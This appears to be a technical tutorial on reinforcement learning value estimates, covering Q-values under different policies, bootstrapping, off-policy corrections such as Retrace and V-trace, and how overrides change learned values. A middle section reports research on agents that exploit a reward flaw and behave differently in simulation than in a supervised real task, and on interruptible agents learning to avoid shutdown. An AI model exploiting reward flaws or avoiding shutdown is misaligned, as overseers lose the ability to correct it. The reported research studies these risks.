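# Comparing Value Estimates Produced Under Different Policies and Bootstrapping Regimes

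## Policies, returns and Q-values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent observes its situation, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new situation, and the cycle repeats. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as choosing the way of behaving that yields the largest expected sum of rewards.

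Many methods for reaching that goal rely on estimates of future reward. One widely used estimate is the Q-value, the total future reward expected if the agent takes a particular action now and then follows a particular policy, or rule for choosing actions. Two Q-values for the same action in the same situation can both be correct and still differ widely if they assume different policies afterwards. In that case, the larger Q-value does not necessarily indicate the better choice.

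### States, rewards and returns

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ. A state describes the agent's current situation, such as the position of a self-driving car or the health of a patient. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything in the past that still matters.

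The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Chen and colleagues call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69. Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that never end. If every run of the task (an episode) ends, γ can equal 1, which makes the return a plain sum of the rewards.

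A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. It may be deterministic, always choosing the same action in a given state, or it may randomise. A rule policy is a fixed, hand-written controller, such as a thermostat law or a set of driving rules. A learned policy is produced by training and may still be changing. The definitions below apply to both kinds, which makes it possible to compare them.

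### Values, advantages and the optimal policy

Two functions measure how good a policy is. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows π from the first action on. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes action a whether or not π would have chosen it, and follows π afterwards:

V^π(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

Q^π(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π]

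Here E stands for the average over everything random, both in the environment and in the policy. Averaging the Q-values of a state, each weighted by the probability that π picks that action, gives back V^π(s). The difference between the two is the advantage:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

The advantage of an action a under a policy π is the gain in expected return from taking a once and then following π, compared with following π throughout. The advantages in any state average to zero when weighted by π's action probabilities. An action with a positive advantage therefore has a higher expected return than π's average in that state, provided π is followed afterward.

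At least one policy always does best from every state, and Chen and colleagues note that a deterministic one suffices. Q* is the Q^π of an optimal policy. It is the right forecast for an agent that will act optimally from the next step on, but it may be far too high for any other agent.

### A two-state example

A small task shows how far apart two correct Q-values can be. The task has no discounting (γ = 1) and no randomness. The agent starts in state A, where it can "exit", which gives a reward of 6 and ends the episode, or "enter", which gives a reward of 0 and leads to state B. In B it can go "left" for a reward of 10 or "right" for a reward of 0, and both actions end the episode.

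The rule policy exits at A and would go right if it reached B. The learned policy enters at A and goes left at B.

The calculation starts at the end and works backwards. Nothing follows an action in B, so the Q-values there don't depend on the policy. Left is worth 10 and right is worth 0. The state B is worth 0 under the rule policy, which goes right, and 10 under the learned policy, which goes left. Exit is worth 6 under both policies, because nothing follows it. Enter gives no reward itself, so its Q-value is the value of B under the same policy.

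| State and action | Q, rule policy | Q, learned policy | Advantage, rule policy | Advantage, learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, exit | 6 | 6 | 0 | −4 |
| A, enter | 0 | 10 | −6 | 0 |
| B, left | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Enter has a Q-value of 0 in one column and 10 in the other. Both are correct, because an agent that enters collects 0 if it then follows the rule policy and 10 if it then follows the learned policy. The learned policy happens to be optimal here, so its column is Q*.

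The rule policy's value of 0 depends entirely on what that policy would do in B, a state it never visits when it chooses its own actions. Watching it run for a year would show only returns of 6, which give no evidence about the 0 or about the policy's advantage of 10 for going left in B.

### The Bellman equations

The backward calculation has a general form, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

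Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q^π(s′, a′)], with s′ drawn from P(· | s, a) and a′ from π(· | s′)

For the optimal Q-function, the best next action takes the place of the policy's next action:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

When an action always leads to the same next state, there is no need to average over s′. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives both equations in this simpler form, which fits the example. Under the rule policy, the value of enter is 0 plus the value of right in B, which equals 0. Under the learned policy, it is 0 plus the value of left in B, which equals 10. The optimality equation takes the larger of 10 and 0, so it also gives 10, without using either policy.

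Each equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1, because its right-hand side is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two different tables of Q-values brings them closer together. The rewards are the same for both tables and cancel, averaging or taking a maximum cannot widen the largest gap between the tables, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. There cannot be two different solutions, because applying the right-hand side would leave both unchanged and the gap between them would not shrink.

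The same property gives a way to calculate the Q-values. If we start with any table and repeatedly apply the right-hand side, the largest error after k rounds is at most γᵏ times its starting size. At γ = 0.99, reducing the error to a hundredth of its starting size takes at most about 460 rounds. In the two-state example γ is 1, so this bound doesn't guarantee that the error shrinks, but two rounds are enough because every episode ends within two steps. If we start from zeros and use the learned policy's equation, the first round sets exit to 6 and left to 10, while enter stays at 0. The second round sets enter to 10, the value of left in B.

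### Waiting for the return, or bootstrapping

These calculations require the rewards and transition probabilities, which are usually unknown, so the agent has to estimate Q-values from experience. In a small task, it can keep a table with one entry for each state-action pair. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, too many for a table, so tasks of that size use a neural network instead. A trained function that outputs Q-values is called a critic.

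Most learning rules for a table share one form. After each experience, the rule moves the old estimate part of the way toward a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [target − Q(s, a)]

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far it moves. The rules differ in the target.

Monte Carlo methods wait until the episode ends and use the observed return as the target. This target contains only rewards the agent received, with no estimates. The drawbacks are delay and noise, since every chance event later in the episode affects the return.

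Bootstrapping methods update an estimate after one step, using the reward just received plus the current estimate of the next state's value. Any error in the next state's estimate passes into the one being updated. If a critic values *left* in B at 15 when the true value is 10, the critic's estimate for *enter* also drifts toward 15 and stays too high until the estimate for B comes down.

In the example, suppose the agent enters and goes left in every episode, with all estimates starting at zero and α = 0.5. After one, two and three episodes, the Monte Carlo estimate for enter is 5, 7.5 and 8.75. The bootstrapped estimate is 0, 2.5 and 5, because information from B moves back one step per episode.

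Bootstrapping can give the better estimate when rewards are random, even though it looks slow in the previous example. Suppose left gives a reward of 20 or 0 with equal probability, so the average is still 10, and the agent has reached B a hundred times by another route but only once from A. If the reward on that one visit from A was 0, Monte Carlo estimates the value of enter as 0. A bootstrapped target uses all the experience from B and comes out near 10, a much better forecast.

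When an episode ends, no state follows, so the bootstrapping target for the last step is just the reward. A program that adds a value estimate for a "next state" counts reward the agent can never collect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes terminal handling and bootstrapping errors in its chapter on common failure modes.

### The targets of Sarsa, Expected Sarsa and Q-learning

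Three widely known rules bootstrap from the next step and differ only in how they value the next state s′.

Sarsa uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes there. Its name spells out the data it needs: state, action, reward, state, action.

Sarsa target: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Expected Sarsa replaces that single action with an average over everything the policy might do.

Expected Sarsa target: r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′), summed over all actions a′

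Q-learning uses the highest estimate, whatever the agent does next.

Q-learning target: r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Suppose an agent has just entered B, its estimates of 10 for left and 0 for right are correct, and its policy goes left nine times in ten. The Sarsa target for enter is 10 when the agent goes left and 0 when it goes right, averaging 9. The Expected Sarsa target is always 9, and the Q-learning target is always 10. Under the rule policy, the Sarsa and Expected Sarsa targets are both 0, while the Q-learning target is still 10. Treating the result of Q-learning on the rule policy's data as the value of that policy would therefore give an error of 10, although a single target doesn't show what each method settles on in the long run.

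*ES-C51* (2025) builds a deep-learning algorithm on Expected Sarsa. According to the paper, relying on one sampled action adds variance to Sarsa's updates, and Expected Sarsa reduces this variance by averaging over actions. The maximum in DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning, can make estimates too high. The paper adds that Expected Sarsa has nonetheless received little attention in deep reinforcement learning.

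### On-policy and off-policy learning

The behaviour policy collects the data, and the target policy is the one whose value the learner estimates. Learning is on-policy when the two are the same and off-policy when they differ.

Singh et al. call an algorithm off-policy if it can update on "hypothetical actions", ones the agent did not execute, and on-policy if it learns only from the experience of the policy it ran. Sarsa in its usual form is on-policy, while Q-learning is off-policy because its target assumes the best next action even when the agent did something else. Expected Sarsa averages the estimates for the possible next actions, and it is on-policy if it weights them by the agent's own probabilities and off-policy if it uses another policy's. If that other policy always picks the action with the highest estimate, Expected Sarsa becomes Q-learning.

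A standard test problem shows that the choice matters in practice. An agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall, and explores by moving at random 10 per cent of the time. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge and is best for an agent that never moves at random. Its agent follows that path while still exploring, so it keeps falling off. Sarsa's values include the penalties for those falls, so its agent takes a longer route further from the cliff and collects more reward during training. If exploration gradually fades to nothing, both methods end up on the short path.

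Off-policy learning allows a single set of records to inform estimates for several policies, including ones that have never run. Estimating one policy's value from another's data is called off-policy evaluation. It works only for the states and actions that the records cover. A log of the rule policy in the two-state example contains only exits, so no algorithm can learn from it that left yields 10.

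### Which decisions depend on the comparison

People compare Q-values to make decisions, and the right comparison depends on the decision. One such decision is which policy to deploy. If every episode starts in A and the chosen policy runs from start to finish, the relevant figures are the state values at A, which are 6 for the rule policy and 10 for the learned one.

Another question is which policy should act now in a system that can switch between them. In A, the answer depends on which policy will be in control at B. Letting the learned policy enter is worth 10 if it keeps control and 0 if the rule policy takes over at the next step.

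The last is which reward model to trust. In many applications nobody can write the reward down, so a trained function scores the outcomes instead. One such model might score going left at 10 and another at 3. Under the second, exit would be the better choice at A. The disagreement would then be about what the outcomes are worth and would not depend on the policies.

All of these decisions require sound estimates, but soundness is hard to check. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus point out in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) that held-out data do not directly reveal the errors in competing Q-functions. A log records the reward and the state that followed each action, but not the true Q-value.

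## Stating the question each value answers

In the two-state example, the enter action has a Q-value of 0 under the rule policy and 10 under the learned policy, entirely because the policies act differently at B. In practice, critics can differ in several other ways at once. These differences are easy to miss because programs usually store a Q-value as a number without recording the assumptions behind it.

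### The six parts of a specification

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) describes a value function as a question about future reward and a learned estimate as an approximate answer. The usual notation, Q^π, includes only the policy, but the paper points out that the value depends equally on the rewards. In a game that gives a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end, the Q-value of a move predicts the result. If each move instead gives a reward of 1 and the ending gives nothing, the Q-value of the same move under the same policy predicts how many more moves the game will last.

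*Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) separates the environment's dynamics from the task, so that many value functions can refer to one environment. Together, the two papers suggest that six things determine a Q-value in a given state: the first action, the target policy, the environment, the reward, the discount and the horizon.

A learned policy that is still training needs a version number, because its Q-values change whenever the policy does. The environment includes everything outside the agent's control, such as the weather or the settings of a simulator. The horizon is where the sum of rewards stops, and its description should include whether anything beyond that point counts. The behaviour policy and the critic's input features do not belong in the question. They affect how close an estimate comes to the value, and Sutton and colleagues keep them separate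 from the functions that define it.

Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026) give all six in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, a study of air conditioning in a simulated four-zone office. They score settings that a language model proposes for the dampers, valve and fan. The simulator applies one proposal for five minutes, and then a frozen learned policy runs the system until 18:00. Weather and occupancy are fixed, the discount is 0.995 per step, and the reward covers energy use and comfort. Proposals for the same moment differ only in the first action, so their scores are directly comparable. Scores from different times of day are not, because a score from 08:20 adds up 116 five-minute rewards and one from 17:20 adds up eight. Shioda et al. also stress that a score is not the return the language model would earn if it stayed in control.

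Before comparing two Q-values, write down the six items for both and mark where they differ. For the two values of enter, the check looks like this:

| Item | Rule policy's value (0) | Learned policy's value (10) | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | Enter | Enter | No |
| Target policy | Exit at A, right at B | Enter at A, left at B | Yes |
| Environment | Two-state task, no takeovers | Two-state task, no takeovers | No |
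| Reward | Exit 6, left 10, others 0 | Exit 6, left 10, others 0 | No |
| Discount | 1 | 1 | No |
| Horizon | End of episode | End of episode | No |

Only the target policy differs, so the gap of 10 measures the effect of changing the policy that acts after entering. A mismatch in the other rows can hide or reverse this effect. If the learned critic's developers had divided all rewards by ten, its value for enter would be 1, which looks worse than the rule critic's 6 for exit. If both critics counted only the first reward, enter would be worth 0 under either policy. Different discounts, or the entropy bonuses that some algorithms add to the reward, distort the comparison in similar ways.

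### What each comparison supports

When two Q-values have the same environment, rewards, discount and horizon, comparing them means comparing two complete plans, each with a first action and the policy followed afterward.

| Comparison | Decision it supports | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions under the same Q^π | Whether to deviate from π once and then return to it | At A under the rule policy, exit is worth 6 and enter 0, so one deviation loses 6 |
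| Q^rule at the rule policy's action, Q^learned at the learned policy's action | Which policy to put in control for good | At A, 6 against 10 favours the learned policy |
| The same action under Q^rule and Q^learned | Which policy to put in control after that action | After enter, 0 against 10 favours the learned policy |
| The same action's advantage under each policy | None, because the baselines differ | Left at B has advantages of 10 and 0 but earns 10 either way |
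| Any of the above, for a system that switches back and forth | None, because neither policy keeps control | The value of enter depends on who acts at B |

When choosing which policy to put in control, we use the state value V^π(s) for a policy that randomises, because it has no single action whose Q-value we could use.

Testing one deviation at a time can miss a good combination. Under the rule policy's Q-values, a single deviation to enter at A loses 6, while a single deviation to go left at B gains 10. If a developer changes only the action at B, the revised policy still exits at A, but its Q-value for entering is now 10 because the agent would then go left. The developer has to calculate new Q-values for the revised policy to see that entering is now worthwhile.

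A deviation from π can safely be made permanent if the new policy's actions have an average Q^π of at least V^π(s) in every state s, without exception. Following the new policy throughout then earns at least as much as following π. Shioda and colleagues use this reasoning to justify their scores but do not claim the guarantee for their trained model. They trained it on only 30 observations, and two different physical states of the building can look identical to the controller. Generalised policy improvement extends the reasoning to several policies and gives a lower bound on the value of one particular way of switching between them.

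### When the rule policy can take over

Suppose the learned policy acts at A, but the rule policy takes over at B with probability p. The expected return from entering is then:

Value of enter = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 10 = 10(1 − p)

Exit is still worth 6. Entering is better than exiting when p is below 0.4 and worse when p is above 0.4. At p = 0.5, entering is worth 5, but the learned critic still estimates it at 10. That estimate is correct for an agent that stays under the learned policy, but not for this system, whose target policy is a mixture of the two policies.

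The Bellman equation for a fixed policy also works for the mixture, with the next action drawn from the rule policy with probability p and from the learned policy otherwise. Averaging the two critics' estimates with the same weights gives the mixture's value in the two-state example, because only one decision remains after entering. In a longer task, the average instead gives the value of choosing one of the two policies at random, with the same probabilities, and following it for the rest of the episode.

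The difference can be large. Suppose that ten states lie between A and the reward of 10, and that a takeover in any of them ends the episode with nothing. If the takeover probability is p = 0.05 per step, averaging the critics gives 9.5. But the agent gets through all ten states with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, so entering is worth just under 6, which makes exit the better choice.

### When the executed action is not the chosen one

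In a takeover, the environment receives a different action from the one the policy chose. This also happens when a human operator interrupts a robot, when a damaged motor carries out a command badly, or when a safety layer changes an unsafe action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys safety layers that replace the unsafe action or move it to the nearest safe one.

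Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the Markov decision process to cover these cases. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. They call π the virtual policy. The empirical policy, π̇, gives the probabilities of the executed actions:

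π̇(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s)

Without modifications, the virtual and empirical policies are identical. In the takeover example, the virtual policy always goes left at B, while the empirical policy goes left with probability 1 − p and right with probability p. The function can also depend on the whole policy, which allows for a supervisor who simulates the agent before letting it act. *Discovering Agents* (2022) represents the same distinction in a causal diagram, where the agent's decision affects the next state only through a separate variable for the possibly overridden action.

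Langlois and Everitt then ask which values the standard algorithms learn if each update uses the executed action, its reward and the next state. The answer depends on how the algorithm estimates that next state's value.

Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, so P_A does not appear in its equation, and the solution is Q* for a world without modifications. Overrides affect only which actions the agent gets to try, and Q-learning converges to Q* as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. In the example, its estimate for enter approaches 10 at any fixed p below 1. At p = 1 the agent never goes left, so it has no experience from which to learn the 10.

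Sarsa has two versions here. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, even if an override replaces that action in the environment. It also converges to Q* if the agent keeps trying every action and its policy gradually becomes greedy (always picking the action with the highest estimate). Empirical Sarsa uses the next action the agent executes. For any fixed policy, the corresponding Bellman equation gives the true values with modifications in effect, including 10(1 − p) for enter. Both versions are on-policy, so calling values "on-policy" does not specify whether they include overrides.

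The empirical values still describe what happens after an *executed* first action. At B, left is worth 10 if it is executed, but an agent that proposes left can expect only 10(1 − p), because the rule policy may override the proposal. A policy that picks the action with the highest empirical value therefore accounts for future overrides but ignores a possible override of its current choice.

A policy that keeps choosing the best action may also have no stable set of empirical values. Suppose a supervisor forces the agent right at B only if its policy always enters at A. If the policy always enters, entering is worth 0 and exiting is better. If it ever exits, the supervisor does not intervene, so entering is worth 10 and the policy should always enter. No policy is therefore the best response to its own values. Langlois and Everitt prove with a different example that the combined equations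 can lack a solution, although the value equation for a fixed policy always has one.

One of their experiments shows how far the two kinds of value can diverge. An agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one, but 10 per cent of the time it is placed in the other. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 3 in the real task and 1 in the simulation. If the agent's policy would exploit the flaw in simulation, a supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. Ignoring discounting, Q* for choosing the real task is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to choose the real task and to exploit the flaw in both places. With the supervisor present, that policy earns 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 on average. Empirical Sarsa learned to choose the simulation, which earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 on average.

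These results generalise earlier work on interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns 0. Without discounting, going outside is worth 1 if the shutdowns are left out and 0.5 if they are counted, so counting them makes sorting the better choice. Orseau and Armstrong proved that interruptions do not change the values Q-learning converges to, provided the agent still explores enough, whereas Sarsa learns the value of the interrupted policy. They also proposed Safe Sarsa, which removes this effect by drawing the next action from the agent's own policy.

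Values that ignore interruptions are meant to keep the robot from learning to avoid being shut down. Someone forecasting how many boxes the robot will bring in needs values that include interruptions.

### Which action the data record

The results above depend on the data recording the actions that were executed. Krasowski and colleagues call this the "safe action" tuple. Their "naive" tuple instead stores the action the policy proposed, along with the reward for the action that was executed.

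Suppose the learned policy proposes left at B and the rule policy overrides it with right, for a reward of 0. With a safe-action record, that 0 updates the estimate for right, and the estimate for left stays at 10. With a naive record, it updates the estimate for left, which settles at 10(1 − p). Q-learning on the naive record then passes 10(1 − p) back to the action enter, so its values reflect the effect of takeovers.

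Recording proposals effectively makes the override part of the environment, so proposing left sometimes has the result of going right. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) calls this a filtered Markov decision process and shows that convergence proofs for standard algorithms still hold when the filtered transition probabilities and rewards replace the original ones, provided the proofs' other conditions are met. Langlois and Everitt note that this approach works only if the override depends on the policy's choice in the current state. It therefore does not cover a supervisor who judges the policy as a whole.

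Mixing the two conventions causes errors. According to *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a common design trains the critic on executed actions but lets the policy choose the proposal with the highest estimate. Whenever the safety filter overrides a proposal, the policy relies on an estimate for an action outside the critic's training data.

However, consistency can require a lot of computation. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) points out that when a critic learns from executed actions, any update that samples a next action from the policy must first pass that action through the filter. In that paper's setting, this would require solving 8,192 small optimisation problems per environment step, taking about three seconds.

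The specification should define the first action as either proposed or executed. It should also treat any override as part of either the target policy or the environment, so that nobody leaves it out or counts it twice.

### Exploration and the cliff

Random exploration also changes the executed action, and Langlois and Everitt list it among the cases their model covers. In the cliff task described earlier, the virtual policy is the route the agent would follow without exploring, and the empirical policy is that route with random moves mixed in. Sarsa's values include the later random moves, unlike Q-learning's.

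The standard grid has four rows of twelve squares, with the cliff filling the bottom row between the start and the goal. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the route has a value of −13 for an agent that never moves at random.

An agent that moves at random 10 per cent of the time has a 2.5 per cent chance of stepping down on any given move, since one random move in four goes that way. The route passes ten squares directly above the cliff, and the chance of getting past all of them is about 0.975¹⁰, or 78 per cent. A fall gives a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start. On average, these falls lower the return by nearly 30 points per episode. Moving the route up by one row adds only two steps. On either route, a random move to the right from the start leads straight off the cliff, but once the agent has left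 the start, it takes at least two badly timed random moves to fall from the higher route.

If the developers switch exploration off at deployment, −13 is the correct forecast for the shortest route. If the deployed agent keeps exploring, that forecast is too high by roughly 30 points or more, and the longer route is the better choice.

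## Finding out what each update rule converges to

The update rule determines which value a critic learns, and this may not be the value the developer specified. A critic labeled "Q-values of the learned policy" may have converged to the value of the policy that collected the data, or of a mixture of policies that has never been used to choose actions.

### How to find a fixed point

The fixed point of an update rule is the set of estimates at which its updates average to zero. Setting each estimate equal to the average target that the data would produce for that state and action gives an equation for the fixed point. If this is some policy's Bellman equation, the rule estimates that policy's value.

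This method finds the fixed point, which is what a critic would estimate with unlimited data in which every action keeps turning up in every state, a table that can hold any set of values exactly, and a step size that shrinks over time. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Using Smooth Convex Envelopes* (Chen, Maguluri and colleagues, 2020) shows that with a constant step size, the estimates keep moving around the fixed point, within a region whose radius is proportional to the step size. Neural networks can only approximate the table, and *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zahavy and colleagues, 2021) points out that combining such approximation with bootstrapping and off-policy data can make the estimates diverge. Limited data add other errors, such as Q-learning's tendency to overestimate.

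In *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning*, Rowland, Dabney and Munos (2019) define an update rule's fixed-point bias as the distance between its fixed point and the target policy's true values. They proved that a rule using limited data cannot combine low bias, low variance and fast convergence across a range of tasks. Several popular rules allow some bias in return for low variance and fast convergence, so a biased fixed point is often deliberate.

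### Eight rules applied to the same data

In the two-state example, entering at A leads to B, where going right earns 0 and going left earns 10. Suppose now that the behaviour policy, μ, goes left with probability 0.1 and the target policy, π, goes left with probability 0.9. Both otherwise go right. State B is then worth 1 under μ and 9 under π. Every rule in the table is applied to μ's data without discounting, and the last column gives the estimate it converges to for entering at A.

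| Rule | Fixed point | Whose value it is | Enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | Q^μ | The behaviour policy's | 1 |
| Sarsa | Q^μ | The behaviour policy's, if μ stays fixed | 1 |
| Expected Sarsa, averaging over π | Q^π | The target policy's | 9 |
| Q-learning | Q* | An optimal policy's | 10 |
| Uncorrected n-step returns, n = 2 | Value of a repeating schedule | A policy that takes n − 1 actions from μ, then one from π, and repeats | 1 |
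| Retrace | Q^π | The target policy's | 9 |
| V-trace, ρ̄ = 1 | Value of π_ρ̄ | A policy between μ and π | 5 |
| Peng's Q(λ), λ = 0.5 | Value of λμ + (1 − λ)π† | The best policy that leaves a share λ of its choices to μ | 5.5 |

Exiting still earns 6, so entering is better according to three of these estimates and worse according to five. Each estimate is correct for the policy in its row. V-trace learns state values, so its estimate in the table is the reward for entering plus the value it learns for B.

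An n-step return adds up n observed rewards and then bootstraps:

Target: r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ Σ π(a | sₙ) Q(sₙ, a)

The rule is "uncorrected" because it does not adjust for the fact that μ chose the actions behind r₁ to rₙ₋₁. Rowland and colleagues show that the estimate converges to the value of a policy that keeps switching between μ and π on a fixed schedule. With n = 1, the rule is Expected Sarsa, and the estimated value of entering is 9. With n = 2, the episode ends before the rule bootstraps, so the estimate is μ's return of 1. Changing n to speed up learning therefore also changes which policy's value the critic estimates. In a longer task with n = 3, μ would choose two of every three later actions.

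Rowland and colleagues note that two strong agents, Rainbow and R2D2, used uncorrected returns and still outperformed agents with corrected ones. The bias from uncorrected returns is small when μ and π rarely disagree, and these agents keep replacing old data with data from newer policies.

### Retrace

Corrections for off-policy data usually use the ratio π(a | s)/μ(a | s), which makes up for actions that the data contain too often or too rarely. In the example, this ratio is 9 for left and 1/9 for right. Correcting for a whole sequence of actions means multiplying their ratios, and the product can become very large. Five lefts in a row give 9⁵, or 59,049, so a few rare sequences can dominate the estimate.

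Retrace, which Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, limits each ratio to 1:

Target: Q(s₀, a₀) + Σ γᵗ c₁…cₜ [rₜ + γ Σ π(a | sₜ₊₁) Q(sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

c = λ min(1, π/μ)

The expression in square brackets is the one-step error, which averages over the actions π would take next. If Q equals Q^π, this error has mean zero after every state and action, and multiplying it by any weight c leaves the mean at zero. Clipping the ratios therefore doesn't change the fixed point. Munos and colleagues proved that Retrace converges to Q^π for any pair of target and behaviour policies. If the target policy gradually becomes greedy, Retrace converges to Q* under mild further conditions.

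A rule can have the right fixed point and still fail to reach it. *Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections* (2016) uses the same one-step errors but weights them by a constant λ without any ratio, and its fixed point is also Q^π for any behaviour policy. According to Munos and colleagues, the convergence guarantee covers only λ below (1 − γ)/(γε), where ε is the largest total difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. For μ and π in the example, ε is 1.6, so at γ = 0.99 the guarantee requires λ below about 0.006. Larger values may still work, but *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (Kozuno, Tang and colleagues, 2021) gives a task in which the off-policy-corrected rule's version for finding an optimal policy swings between two Q-functions forever.

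### Deriving the V-trace fixed point

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, designed V-trace for a system in which many machines collect data with slightly outdated copies of a policy. It also clips the ratios, but it does so in two places:

Target: V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ c₀…cₜ₋₁ ρₜ [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

ρ = min(ρ̄, π/μ) and c = min(c̄, π/μ)

Here the one-step error contains only the action sampled from μ. The weight ρ has to convert an average over μ's actions into an average over π's, and clipping ρ leaves that conversion incomplete.

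At the fixed point, the weighted error averages zero in every state. Writing Q(s, a) for the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, this means:

Σ μ(a | s) min(ρ̄, π(a | s)/μ(a | s)) [Q(s, a) − V(s)] = 0

Multiplying μ into the minimum turns the weight into min(ρ̄μ, π). Solving for V(s) gives:

V(s) = Σ min(ρ̄μ, π) Q(s, a) / Σ min(ρ̄μ, π)

This is the Bellman equation of a policy π_ρ̄ that picks each action with probability proportional to min(ρ̄μ, π). In the example with ρ̄ = 1, the weight for right is min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1 and the weight for left is min(0.1, 0.9) = 0.1, so each action has probability 0.5 and V-trace gives B a value of 5.

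In 100 visits to B, μ goes right 90 times and left 10 times. Each right has a ratio of 1/9, so the 90 rights count as 10. Each left has a ratio of 9, but clipping reduces that ratio to 1, so the 10 lefts still count as 10. The result is an even split. Without clipping, the weighted counts would be 10 rights and 90 lefts, which gives a value of 9.

For ρ̄ between 1/9 and 9, the value in this example is 10ρ̄/(1 + ρ̄). It is 8 at ρ̄ = 4 and reaches π's value of 9 at ρ̄ = 9, where the clip no longer has any effect. At or below 1/9, it is μ's value of 1. Entering looks better than exiting only if ρ̄ is above 1.5, so changing the clipping constant alone can reverse the choice at A.

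Espeholt and colleagues tried ρ̄ at 1, 10 and 100 and found that 1 worked best. The bias matters less in their system because μ is usually only a few updates behind π. If μ went left with probability 0.8 instead of 0.1, V-trace would value B at 8.9, close to 9. However, they judged the settings by the trained agents' scores, which do not show that the critic's values are accurate for π. Someone who later uses the critic to compare policies needs to know ρ̄ and how old the data were.

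### Why the other constant changes only the speed

The weights c determine how much a temporal-difference error at one step changes the estimates for earlier states. With c̄ = 0, each update uses only the next step, so the effect of a reward moves back one state at a time. A larger c̄ carries that effect further back in a single update but increases variance, because the rule multiplies these weights together.

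The weights c do not affect the limit, for the same reason as in Retrace. At the fixed point, the error weighted by ρ averages zero in every state the agent reaches. The weights c that multiply this error depend only on earlier actions, so the product also averages zero. Espeholt and colleagues prove that the fixed point is unique whenever c̄ is no larger than ρ̄ and the average of ρ stays above zero in every state.

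*Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (Chen, Maguluri and colleagues, 2021) extends this separation to a family of rules in which one set of weights determines the limit and the other affects only speed and variance. The family includes Q-trace, a version of V-trace that learns Q-values. Q-trace multiplies the next Q-value by the clipped ratio but does not divide by the sum of the weights, so clipping affects it differently. At ρ̄ = 1, it bootstraps from 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 in state B, where V-trace would use 5.

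That 1 equals μ's value only by coincidence. If the reward were 10 for right and 20 for left, B would have a value of 11 under μ and 19 under π, and V-trace would give 15. Q-trace would bootstrap from 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, which is lower than either reward and so isn't the value of any policy.

### Variants that move the target

*A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) softens the clip by mixing the clipped ratio with the unclipped one. With equal parts of each and ρ̄ = 1, the weights in B become 0.1 for right and 0.5 for left, and the value rises from 5 to 8.3. The agent adjusts the mix while it trains, so two saved copies of its critic can have different fixed points even if μ and π are the same for both.

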